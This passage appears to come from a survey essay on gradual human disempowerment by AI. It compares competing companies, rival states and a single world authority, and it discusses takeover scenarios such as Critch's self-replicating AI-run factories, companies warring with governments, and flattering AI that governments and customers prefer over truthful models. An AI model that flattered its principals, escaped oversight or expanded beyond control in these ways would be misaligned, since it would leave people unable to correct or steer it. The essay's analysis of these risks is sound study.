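A third commenter explained why even a cautious company might refuse to stop. It might put the chance of a good outcome at 80 per cent if it leads the race and 60 per cent if a rival does, so it would expect stopping alone to lower that chance by 20 percentage points. But if each company or country believes it is the most responsible, they all have a reason to keep going, even if none is greedy or reckless.

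Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also push companies towards safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media can sometimes have a similar effect.

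This shows that competitive pressure doesn't always work against people. But the effect on hiring depends on companies needing human researchers. It is a case of implicit alignment, and it will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because a company that hires hardly anyone has no reason to worry about why candidates turned it down.

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports coordinating with China while the United States keeps its export controls. Salib expects China to reject a similar arrangement. Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

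Lifland's plan resembles the conditional strategy in the repeated game, where each side holds back as long as the other does. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If he is right about the time needed, restraint by a single company or country would not be enough.

### Leaders whom the harm would spare

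Leaders would have little reason to prevent some harms, even if they could. Davidson imagines that in the worst case they could wait in a bunker, or have their brains scanned, while their AI systems compete outside, and later take control of whatever the systems have acquired. Citizens without powerful AI systems would have nothing to take control of afterwards.

One of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they would be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which their AI would take over and pursue its own goals. Rulers who refused because they cared about the distant future would find it harder to keep up with those who accepted.

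Davidson considers a similar trade, in which a group raises its relative status by 5 per cent over twenty years but accepts an extra 1 per cent chance of catastrophe afterwards. If twenty groups do this and the risks are independent, the total extra risk is about 18 per cent. The groups cannot all rise relative to one another, so they run the risk for nothing. Davidson expects most people to refuse, because they will know they may live for a very long time, and people who already have excellent lives have more to lose.

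Leaders may also avoid advisers who would warn them of such risks. A commenter asked Davidson why political leaders now so often choose or listen to bad advisers when good ones are available. Truthful AI will not change this by itself, because a president who dismisses an economist for bringing bad news can just as easily switch to a more flattering model.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

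Davidson accepts that all humans could conceivably lose power even if researchers solve alignment. But he guesses this is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Ordinary people can lose their influence simply because states and companies stop needing them. Leaders would lose theirs too only if they lacked or ignored good advice, or failed to agree with each other when their own power was at stake.

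He also tried unusually hard to prove himself wrong. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular customers. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to coordinate, and democratic checks and balances would make coordination harder. None of these people expects to die. The loss is that AI systems use most of the world's resources for things no human values, while people adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. In one version, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives its owner a tiny benefit and diverts more than 99 per cent of the value to the AI's own purposes.

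That version clearly involves misaligned AI, so Davidson tried a second version in which the alignment problem is solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI but stop selling it because it draws attention to the harm they are doing. Customers prefer AI that praises them and their political party, and governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. Eventually the companies deceive themselves too, and their staff have no truthful AI to consult. A minority still want the truth but cannot persuade the rest, who treat every warning as an attack.

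He found this more convincing than he had expected, though not very likely. Customers will demand accurate answers wherever they can check them, and an AI trained to be accurate on those questions may be honest about others too. Employees of AI companies also have strong personal reasons to want the truth, and could use honest models internally even if they didn't sell them. This reply is fairly persuasive about questions such as whether a bridge will stand, but less so about whether a country's people will still have any influence in thirty years, which nobody can check in time.

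An agreement is also harder to sustain when more leaders are party to it. Suppose each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to it in a given year, independently of the others. Two parties will both keep to it about 90 per cent of the time, but all twenty in Davidson's scenario will do so only about 36 per cent of the time. He expects power to be concentrated among fewer leaders than this, which would make agreement easier. Most people's loss of influence may therefore improve the remaining leaders' chances of keeping control.

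The American and Chinese commitments so far would easily fit such an outcome. AI could stay "always under human control" in a country where one person controlled all of it. The commitments deal with incidents, misuse and military decisions, all of which could threaten the leaders, but do not mention jobs, votes or how much say citizens have.

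## A single power with no rivals

Suppose rival states merged into one world authority, a singleton whose AI systems obey it. Machines can still do all the work, companies still compete for customers, and people still vote and watch films. This case separates the causes of disempowerment that depend on rivalry between states from those that would remain even under a perfect peace treaty.

### What stops and what continues

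Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why states will adopt AI. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind others. AI can also run public services more cheaply and put new regulations into effect almost instantly. Finally, human officials sometimes take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders on principle, and AI does not, as long as it stays under control. Only the first reason depends on foreign rivals. Under a single world authority, the wish for reliable officials might even grow, because its leaders could lose power only to people inside it.

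The other causes of disempowerment divide in a similar way.

| Cause | Under one authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arms races and accidental wars between states | Stop | No other state exists, though civil war is still possible |
| Countries loosening their rules to attract companies | Stops | Companies have nowhere else to go |
| Boards giving up check-ins to keep pace with competitors | Weakens if the authority forbids it | One law can bind every company |
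| Companies buying stronger AI than citizens can afford | Weakens if the authority limits private AI | Nobody can buy it abroad |
| Falling wages | Continues | Machines still do the work more cheaply |
| The state's shrinking need for taxpayers and soldiers | Continues | Machines still supply the revenue and the force |
| AI producing most of the culture | Continues | It is still cheap and appealing |
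| Officials approving whatever AI recommends | Continues | Checking still takes time |

A world authority could at least stop its own taxes from making wages fall sooner. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social security contributions and obey minimum-wage laws when they hire people, but face few such costs when they use AI. For example, a company might pay 100 for a worker, including 30 in tax, and 80 for an untaxed AI that does the same job. It would choose the AI, although the worker would be cheaper without the tax. A tax of 30 on the AI would save the job, and no company could avoid it by moving abroad. But if the cost of the AI fell to 10, the tax would have to exceed 90, and the job would then exist only because of the tax.

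### How rivalry changes the treatment of people

In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that competitive pressure strongly affects how much states support human flourishing. They write, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An invention that seems beneficial can therefore leave people worse off if it makes unequal societies more competitive.

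Suppose a state spends 30 units on schools and clinics, which raise its output by 40. A rival that closes its own falls behind by 10. After automation, schools and clinics raise output by only 5, so a state that keeps them has 25 less to spend on its army than a rival that has closed them. It may have to close them too, even if its rulers and voters would all prefer not to. A world authority that keeps its schools and clinics also gives up 25, but it has no rival that could conquer it.

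In this example, rivalry benefits people before automation, which fits Duvenaud's view that rivalry helped to create democracy. A world authority founded today would therefore remove a pressure that still does some good, whereas one founded after machines had taken over the work would mostly remove a harmful pressure.

Some historical evidence suggests that rivalry makes states adopt technology faster. *Technological Change and the International System*, by the political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad, examines how states adopted technology over two hundred years. Countries adopted it faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and changes in concentration affected later adoption. Governments' efforts to promote new technology also coincided with worries about rising foreign competition. On this evidence, a world authority would probably adopt AI more slowly than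 rival states would. It is hard to say how much more slowly, because the great powers of the past two centuries always had rivals of some kind.

Rivalry between states may have less effect on how much rulers take from their people than Tilly thought. He held that war drove states to extract more resources, but *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions this, because leaders also have competitors at home and try to maximise their resources whatever is happening abroad. If that is right, the ministers of a world authority would still compare the revenue from a school with that from a data centre, and many would choose the data centre.

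### What an unhurried authority could do

An authority with no rivals could let people check its AI's decisions without the risk of being overtaken. If these checks cut its growth from 30 to 20 per cent a year, as in the earlier example of two states, it would take about 50 years instead of 35 to become 10,000 times richer.

The authority could also ban an AI race outright. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies will be the ones whose people have the least influence. A limit that applied everywhere would prevent this. Inspectors could examine any data centre without raising fears that they would pass its secrets to a rival government. The commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* who wanted to ban private AI suggested that a government, a coalition or an AI singleton with good values could do it.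 The commenter expected that, without a ban, people who started out powerful and let their AI act with little supervision would get ahead.

Companies would still have a reason to cheat, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the temptation to grow as the restrictions become more costly. Suppose skipping human review saves a company $10 million a year and inspectors catch one offender in ten. A fine has to exceed $100 million to deter the company. If better AI raises the saving to $1 billion, the fine has to exceed $10 billion, which the company may be unable to pay. The authority would do better to inspect more often, and would probably use AI to do it.

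### Competition among officials

Inside a world government, departments would still compete for money and officials for promotion. One official might read every recommendation from an AI and settle 20 cases a week, while another with the same AI might approve them unread and settle 200. If their boss promotes whoever settles more cases, careful officials will become rare in senior posts. The boss could change the rule for everyone without worrying about foreign competition, but would first have to notice that careful work was worth the delay.

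*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how such habits might become permanent. AI systems that try to hold people's attention make sudden, upsetting events seem more urgent than slow dangers. Governments move money and staff from prevention to visible crises, and experts on long-term problems leave. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so officials delegate more to AI, get less practice and become worse at questioning it. The AI keeps pursuing values that people set years earlier and that hardly anyone can still revise. People still vote, but their representatives mostly ratify what the AI proposes.

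Sahoo models this with an equation for people's capacity to challenge AI decisions:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*u*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate, and *u* is 1 if they leave their capacity unused and 0 if they exercise it. Officials who delegate everything and never practise lose 17 per cent of their capacity a year, and half of it in under four years. Losing half takes just over eight years if they delegate everything but keep practising.

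The equation has no term for training or recruitment, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo reports that the loss becomes irreversible after 8 to 50 years, whether it is slow or fast. This follows from the equation, because capacity that shrinks every year and cannot recover will eventually fall below any threshold. The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo says that American federal spending on prevention was $150 billion in 2007, about 86 per cent of all federal spending. Total federal spending that year was more than $2.5 trillion, so the true share would have been around 5 per cent.

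Even without the numbers, Sahoo's argument plausibly explains how officials could lose control with no foreign rival and no malice. It also gives a good reason to distrust formal appeals. If AI systems judge the appeals and almost none succeed, people may still assume they have a say because a procedure exists.

Sahoo would give prevention its own budget, which only a supermajority could change, and require people to deliberate on some important decisions however long it took. Regions and generations would debate their values in separate forums, and companies would face limits on political spending. Sahoo accepts that all this is wasteful by ordinary standards. A state with rivals might be unable to tolerate the waste, whereas a world authority could. But its officials would have to want these reforms, and those promoted for approving everything quickly might not.

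### Nowhere else to go

Companies would lobby a world authority as they lobby governments now. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. A tobacco company that won over one government still had to deal with the others, and a country that restricted smoking could show the rest what happened. Under a world authority, a company would have only one government to win over, and its critics could not point to a country that did things differently.

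Unhappy citizens couldn't move abroad either. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) draws on a 1961 analysis of metropolitan areas by Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, who showed that many independent local governments could provide public services without a central authority. These governments had to compete because residents could leave. A world authority could keep some of this competition by letting provinces govern themselves and giving everyone the right to move between them.

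However, the right to leave gives people influence only if somebody wants them to stay. A province has a reason to improve if it would otherwise lose taxpayers, but one that pays each resident 140 a year and gets nothing back saves money whenever someone leaves. Rival states would have just as little reason to keep or attract such people, so AI would weaken this protection even without a world authority.

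Another commenter on Kulveit's post argued that much of gradual disempowerment happens because people cannot easily leave a society that disempowers them. The commenter hoped that fusion power and other new technologies would let people live in space colonies without giving up much. This would help people whom nobody needs, because they could live without depending on others. But an authority that can prevent any serious rival from arising can also stop people from leaving, and it might do so if it feared that a colony would become a rival.

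### A culture with no competitors

The economist Robin Hanson argues that weak competition is already damaging culture, and he calls the result cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then a single dominant elite culture across the world. He says this culture has to cope with an economy that doubles in less than twenty years, while the activists people most admire push for changes that have little to do with its survival. Cultures now rarely die out because of health, wealth and peace. The main remaining pressure comes from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

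*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains that Hanson reasons by analogy with biology. He thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A single culture can change a great deal with no competitor to show that the changes are harmful. He sees falling fertility as a sign that this is happening.

Cultural variety might matter because some cultures can escape a mistake that ruins others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 separate cultures of equal size each have an independent 10 per cent chance of adopting a ruinous belief. About ten will adopt it, and people in the other 90 can learn from the mistake. If the whole world has one culture, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone adopts the belief. The average number of victims is the same, but with one culture nobody may be left to help them recover.

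But cultural drift might also be good. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* raises the objection that people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land, and would have thought such changes terribly maladaptive. Few people today would want a world authority to have frozen the values of 1500. The objection is strong if "adaptive" means only that a culture survives and spreads, since a culture can do both while treating its people badly. It is weaker when applied to changes that their own supporters would regret if they could see the results.

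A world authority could enforce its founders' values for too long, or let values drift with no other society for comparison. But rivalry would give less protection against harmful drift once machines did all the work, because a country could then thrive even if its people did not. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against a world authority founded while societies still depend on people.

### Who controls the authority?

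If one person controlled the authority, she would keep all her influence while everyone else depended on her goodwill. This would be the most extreme form of power concentration. She would have no military reason either to neglect people or to keep them healthy. She could restore their influence with a single order, but nobody could force her to, and no foreign government could shelter her opponents.

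An electorate would have a much stronger reason to use the extra time that comes from having no rivals. Voters could insist on human approval for important decisions and tax machines to pay for everyone's income without driving companies abroad. But they would still have to make the authority obey them after it stopped needing their work.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2017) model the relationship between rulers and citizens as a contest in which each side can invest in its own power. The result may be a weak state, a despotic one, or one that remains in competition with its citizens, depending partly on how much power each side starts with. Societies with similar economies and outside influences can end up with very different states, so the absence of foreign rivals would not determine which kind a world authority became. Starting with strong courts, parties and unions would help, but the contest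 could still tip towards despotism if AI multiplied the state's power by ten and the citizens' by two.

The authority might also be an institution that no person really directs. Thousands of officials would approve recommendations in their own fields, the AI would faithfully pursue the authority's written goals, and the head of government would sign whatever they were given. Everyone, including the people at the top, could then lose influence without any rivalry between states.

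States with rivals sometimes discover that their institutions are failing when they lose a war or fall behind. A world authority would get no such warning, and its officials might go on approving AI recommendations for generations. But if an honest AI alerted them to the problem, they could spend years learning to govern again without a foreign power exploiting the delay, provided the constitution still allowed it and enough of them wanted to.

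## Does the number of powers sort good futures from bad ones?

A world authority could let its people govern or let them become irrelevant, and so could a group of rival states. Yet people who write about advanced AI often start by dividing futures into unipolar and multipolar ones. This division is useful only if people keep their influence more reliably in one kind of future than in the other.

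### The seven cases compared

| Case | Number of powers | Whom the AIs serve | What drives the loss | Who loses influence | Would removing rival powers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated companies | Any | Boards and shareholders | Supervision slows a company down | Directors and shareholders | Only if the remaining power also restrained the companies |
| An economy without human work | Any | Owners of capital | Machines work for less | Wage earners, and perhaps small investors | No |
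| A state that doesn't need its citizens | Any | The government or its leaders | Machines supply the money and the force | Citizens, and perhaps officials | No, though it would remove one reason to neglect people |
| A culture produced by AI | Any | Media and AI companies, and their customers | AI content is cheap and appealing | Possibly everyone, including rulers | No |
| Personal AI representatives | Any | Each person, company or state has its own | Richer principals get stronger AI | People with weak representatives | No, but one power could limit private AI everywhere |
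| Rival states | Two or more | National leaders | No leader wants to fall behind | Citizens first, then leaders if they cannot agree | It would stop the race between states |
| A single power | One | The authority | Officials stop checking, and nobody needs the public | Most people, and perhaps the officials too | It has none |

Only the last two cases require a particular number of powers. The others could happen in a world with two hundred states or just one. Several involve fierce competition among companies, officials or ideas, and there would still be many of each under a world government.

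In nearly every case, an institution once needed people for something that AI now does faster or more cheaply. Whoever runs the institution stops relying on people, and the AI helps because its principal wants it to. Personal representatives are a partial exception, since everyone who has one gains something, and the problem is that some people gain much more.

The cases differ most in what stops people from reversing the loss. Directors who give up check-ins would prefer that every company kept them, but none wants to be the first to bring them back. Leaders who let machines make military decisions face the same problem, and a binding agreement would solve it for both groups. A government that no longer needs its citizens could restore their influence without anyone else's agreement, but it has little reason to, so its citizens need some leverage over it. Officials who have forgotten how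 to question their AI, or people whose tastes it has changed, may see nothing to reverse. The number of powers directly affects only the first of these obstacles, the difficulty of going first.

### Four possible worlds

Suppose people keep their collective influence if a large part of the adult population can still change major decisions about the economy and the state without violence, and have lost it otherwise. Combining this distinction with the number of powers gives four hypothetical worlds.

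| | People keep their influence | People lose their influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Many powers** | Countries that compete for residents | Peaceful countries that nobody steers |
| **One power** | A federation that voters can overrule | An authority bound to an old charter |

In the first world, fifteen countries have automated nearly all their work. Under a treaty, they pay part of their AI revenue into a common fund, which pays each country according to how many people choose to live there. Each government therefore wants residents, who can leave if it ignores them. Every year, each legislature reviews the goals of its government's AI, and foreign inspectors check that the legislature can still change those goals. While the treaty lasts, rivalry between the countries restores some of the implicit alignment that automation removed, but the treaty might collapse if the richest countries stopped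 paying.

Without the fund, the same fifteen countries might live in peace and pay everyone a comfortable income, but still end up in the second world. In their elections, every party promises to follow the AI's advice because the last government that ignored it caused a recession. Nobody has changed an AI's goals for forty years, and the people who knew how to do it have died. A country that wanted to relearn would have to accept slower growth than the other fourteen.

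The federation has a single elected parliament, and its citizens own voting shares in the largest companies. Last year its AI proposed a reorganisation of farming that would have made people 10 per cent richer. Voters disliked what it would do to the countryside, so the parliament dropped it. No foreign power could take advantage of the decision.

The authority in the fourth world faithfully follows a charter that its founders wrote a century ago. Four fifths of the provinces must approve any change to the charter, and no amendment has ever passed. People live well and vote every five years, but no election has changed any part of the budget by more than 1 per cent.

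The definition above groups a world dictatorship with this authority, even though one person in the dictatorship has enormous influence. The table would need another column to distinguish concentration of power from a loss of influence by everyone.

If all four worlds are possible, nobody can tell whether people steer a world just by counting its powers. The number of powers could still be a good predictor, just as smoking is an excellent guide to who is at risk of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Knowing that all four worlds are possible isn't enough to work out how much the number of powers changes the odds that people steer.

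### Why the number might still matter

Critch gives a good reason to think that the number of powers changes the odds of a good future. In the fast version of the Production Web, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a company releases free software for creating organisations run entirely by AI. Dozens of these organisations exist within 60 days. By the end of the first year they are giving away 100,000 houses a day, which makes them very popular. In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and leads to five more a day until it runs out of resources.

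Critch is sure that a singleton could build such factories too, but he thinks they may be more likely in a multipolar world because competition favours whoever produces things fastest. His story also suggests that a treaty is a poor substitute for a single authority. The three organisations divide up the Earth to avoid a conflict, but each then expands and fortifies its part as quickly as it can in case of a later war, and people still die out.

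The number of powers also determines whether one actor can apply a remedy. Suppose each power has an 80 per cent chance of adopting a particular remedy, independently of the others.

| Number of powers | Chance that all adopt it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 11% | More than 99.99% |

The number of powers affects the prospects of most remedies, but not always in the same direction. A limit on automation that puts anyone who adopts it at a disadvantage may work only if everyone adopts it, so one power is best. More powers are better if the remedy is a new way for citizens to overrule a ministry's AI, because one country may be enough to show that it works, whereas a single power would have a 20 per cent chance of never trying it.

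Counting powers is also much easier than measuring influence. A government planning for the next ten years can find out roughly who its rivals are, but it may have no idea how often its own ministers will reject an AI's advice in 2036.

### What the count leaves out

A power can survive long after people have stopped directing it. Duvenaud asked Wiblin how kings ended up in "this figurehead role where they have very little room to manoeuvre". Britain remained one country as its monarchs lost their authority. If officials in every state gradually began to approve whatever their AI recommended, the number of powers would not change.

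The number of powers can also change because people have lost control. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine robotics companies that can mine, manufacture and defend themselves without outside help. Their employees become more loyal to the company than to the country. One company destroys foreign spy drones and then attacks the country that sent them, without its own government's permission. When the government tries to restrain it, the conflict spreads until companies in many countries are at war with their governments. This world has more powers at the end than at the beginning because governments could no longer control the companies. The increase was partly an effect of that loss of control, so it can't fully explain how this world turned out.

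### Other ways to sort the risks

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, point out that one could sort all AI risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. This scheme would be exhaustive but uninformative. They consider a scheme useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Sorting futures by the number of powers meets this standard where the remedy is a treaty between states, but it is not much help to citizens whose own government no longer needs them.

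Critch and Russell first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is accountable for the AI that causes harm. If not, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. Their real-world example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. If a unified group is accountable, they ask what it expected and intended. Its AI may have had a much bigger effect than the group expected, or a worse one. The group may have foreseen the harm and not cared, or it may have meant to cause harm, as a criminal gang or a state at war does.

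Their scheme separates situations that polarity treats as the same. If a world authority built all the AI itself and knowingly let it push people aside, the problem would be wilful indifference, and the remedy would be to hold its leaders to account. If the authority left the job to a thousand companies, none of which did much damage alone, the problem would be diffusion of responsibility, and the companies would need common rules. The drawback is that most of the seven cases involve many actors who each play a small part, so nearly all of them would fall under diffusion of responsibility.

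Critch's earlier scheme was a grid that combined polarity with the speed of AI development. He filled in only the multipolar half, with slow and fast stories, and asked readers not to focus too much on speed. Speed does matter for planning a response, because governments have years to act in the slow Production Web and only months in the fast one. But they fail in both, so the grid does not separate good outcomes from bad ones either.

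Critch and Tsimerman classify extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill people: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual or AI itself. In their story about unintended extinction, robots gain legal rights because many people come to see them as friends. The robots then join the workforce, win the vote in some places and eventually outnumber human voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and the remaining people have too little money or political power to save their food supply. These robots are legal persons with interests of their own, so this is not a case of AI serving human principals. The scheme also covers only futures in which nearly everyone dies, so it leaves out those in which people are rich and healthy but powerless.

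*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem might be manageable by itself, but together they leave society fragile.

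Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe resembles gradual disempowerment more closely than the other schemes do, but it doesn't quite fit because it ends in collapse. An economy that no longer needs people might be extremely robust. The authority with the old charter, for example, could last for a thousand years without collapsing.

It may be more useful to ask who could still restore people's influence, and why they don't. If they are all waiting for one another to act, they need an agreement. If they benefit from people's loss of influence, someone has to gain power over them. If they haven't noticed the loss, they need better information. This too is a rough guide, because the same government may have all three problems, and it is often hard to tell beforehand whether a government is unable or just unwilling to act. But it points to different remedies for cases that we would group together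 if we only counted powers.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would enter any of these futures without resisting. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse but ignores feedback that might slow or stop the process. In Jedlička's view, their scenarios show society as passive while technology transforms it, and leave out the mechanisms through which people have actually responded to new technology.

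One such mechanism is organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand protection from AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Other people will depend on AI companies for their living and will defend those companies. The two groups could become hostile political blocs.

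Countries may also respond differently. The European Union has traditionally regulated markets and protected workers, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over industry and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Early choices can be hard to undo, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846.

Jedlička's term "social singularity" means a sudden social change caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough arrives. People who believe that AI will soon make them powerless might vote, strike or riot in time to prevent it. A prediction of gradual disempowerment could then turn out false because people believed it.

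The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider redistribution and revolution and explain why both might fail. But they say much less about the earlier years, when people could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders. Jedlička is right that a lot could happen in those years.

The outcome depends on how strong the resistance is and how long it lasts. Suppose people start with 100 units of influence and automation removes 4 units a year. If resistance wins back a tenth of the accumulated loss each year, people end up with 60 units, because a tenth of the missing 40 is 4. If it wins back a twentieth, they end up with 20. If it wins back a twenty-fifth or less, they eventually lose everything. Strikes will probably win back less and less as companies need fewer workers. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of loom-breaking was often short-lived, even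 at a time when factories still needed people.

Sorting futures by polarity is also difficult because outcomes could differ between countries. Europeans might keep their influence while Americans lose theirs, in which case the world as a whole would fit into neither column of the table above. Competition could eventually force the more cautious countries to follow the others, but the mixture could last for decades, long enough for people in one country to see what had gone wrong in another.

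Jedlička does not predict that resistance will succeed. Some of the paper's paths still lead to disempowerment, and events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before a revolution suddenly interrupted them. The paper does not estimate how likely each path is. It therefore gives good reason to be less certain of a smooth decline, but much weaker reason to expect that people will stay in control.

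### What the probabilities refer to

Two of the main participants in the debate have given numbers.

| Who and when | What would have to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2021 | Two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology, until humanity dies out against its will this century | At least 10% |
| Critch, 2021 | A single power takes over the world | At most about 3% |
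| Critch, 2024 | People gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI after it exists, and die out as a result | 50% |
| Davidson, 2025 | All humans lose power although researchers have solved alignment | A tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI |

None of these estimates covers gradual disempowerment in general. Critch's figures for gradual loss cover only futures that end in extinction, so they leave out those in which people survive comfortably but have no influence. Davidson's estimate includes those futures but excludes ones in which a few humans stay in charge.

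The 2021 figures do not show that worlds with many powers are at least three times as dangerous as worlds with one, because they also depend on how likely each kind of world is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a multipolar world is 90 per cent and the chance of a unipolar one is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the overall chance of a multipolar disaster is exactly 10 per cent, and of a unipolar disaster exactly 3 per cent. Then about 11 per cent of multipolar worlds end badly, compared with 30 per cent of unipolar ones.

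Critch may have become far more pessimistic between 2021 and 2024, but the two estimates do not prove it. He gave the 2021 estimates as prices in an imaginary betting market, where he would buy at 10 per cent and sell at 3, so his true estimate of the gradual danger could have been well above 10 per cent. The 2024 forecast, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, is also for a somewhat different event, because it no longer requires that extinction be against everyone's will. He expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that pushes humans out, and to gain power by doing so until they died too, which could happen even if their AI obeyed them perfectly.

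Critch's 50 per cent chance of gradual extinction is in addition to a 35 per cent chance that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first AGI systems. If humanity avoids that, which he thought 65 per cent likely, the chance of gradual extinction becomes 50/65, or about 77 per cent. He expected most of the danger to come between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050.

Davidson's estimate in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a ratio, so the probability it implies depends on how likely the dangers he compares it with are. If those dangers have a 30 per cent chance, the chance of everyone losing power despite solved alignment is 3 per cent, and if they have a 5 per cent chance, it is 0.5 per cent. Davidson would also count some of the futures in Critch's 50 per cent as power concentration or misalignment, so the two disagree less than their figures suggest. They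 still disagree a good deal, because Davidson thinks people with honest AI would stop before they destroyed themselves.

Another participant in the debate put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40 per cent, and thought a direct takeover by scheming AI much less likely. The 40 per cent combines outcomes that Davidson separates, so we can't use it to check his factor of ten. All these numbers are guesses by people who have thought hard about the subject, and none comes from data on how often societies lose control of their institutions.

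### Can anyone measure influence?

Sorting futures by whether people keep their influence requires a way to measure that influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of important company decisions that AI makes, the complexity of laws, and AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how much money AI spends without supervision, how much popular content people still create, how many people have close relationships with AI, and what role AI plays in courts and security forces. They suggest paying particular attention to areas such as lobbying, where money turns into political power.

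They admit that it is hard to judge how well a whole society serves its people, because there is often nothing outside the society to compare it with. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people exercise influence from AI that takes that influence away. If AI makes 90 per cent of a company's decisions, for example, the owners may have lost control or may have an excellent assistant.

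One critic suggested defining control more concretely, as whether something happens when people want it to. At the extreme, anything that all humans chose would happen. But even now, most citizens of a democracy could want a particular data centre switched off and not get their way, because the law protects its owner. People have therefore never had complete control, and it isn't clear that they should, because a measure that rose whenever a majority could do as it liked would also rise if a country abolished its courts.

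A better measure would focus on decisions where the public and the AI disagree. Suppose that in each of two countries, the public and the government's AI agree on 90 of 100 important decisions. In the first country, the public gets its way in nine of the other ten, and in the second, in only one. The public gets what it wants 99 per cent of the time in the first country and 91 per cent in the second. Both governments look responsive, but people in the second have almost no power to overrule the AI. Even this measure would fail if the AI had persuaded people to want what it was going to recommend.

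More recent indexes, such as Sahoo's for culture and Oberman's for one person with an adviser, cover parts of the problem. Neither was designed to measure whether humanity as a whole still steers the economy and the state, and combining them would require a theory of how the parts interact.

For example, suppose one country scores 20 for economic influence, 80 for cultural influence and 80 for political influence, while another scores 60 for each. Both average 60, but the first is better off if people can use strong political influence to regain economic influence, and the second is better off if losing one kind of influence usually leads to losing the others. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about this same issue, whether the economy, culture and the state keep one another aligned with human interests, so any index has to rest on an assumption about who is right.

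Measuring whether a loss is permanent is even harder, because people who have not tried to take back a decision may not know whether they can. A country could test this once a year by having its legislature choose a few important AI systems at random, change one of their goals, and record how long the change took to have an effect. If it took two weeks in the first year and eight months in the tenth, people would know that they were losing control before they had lost it entirely.
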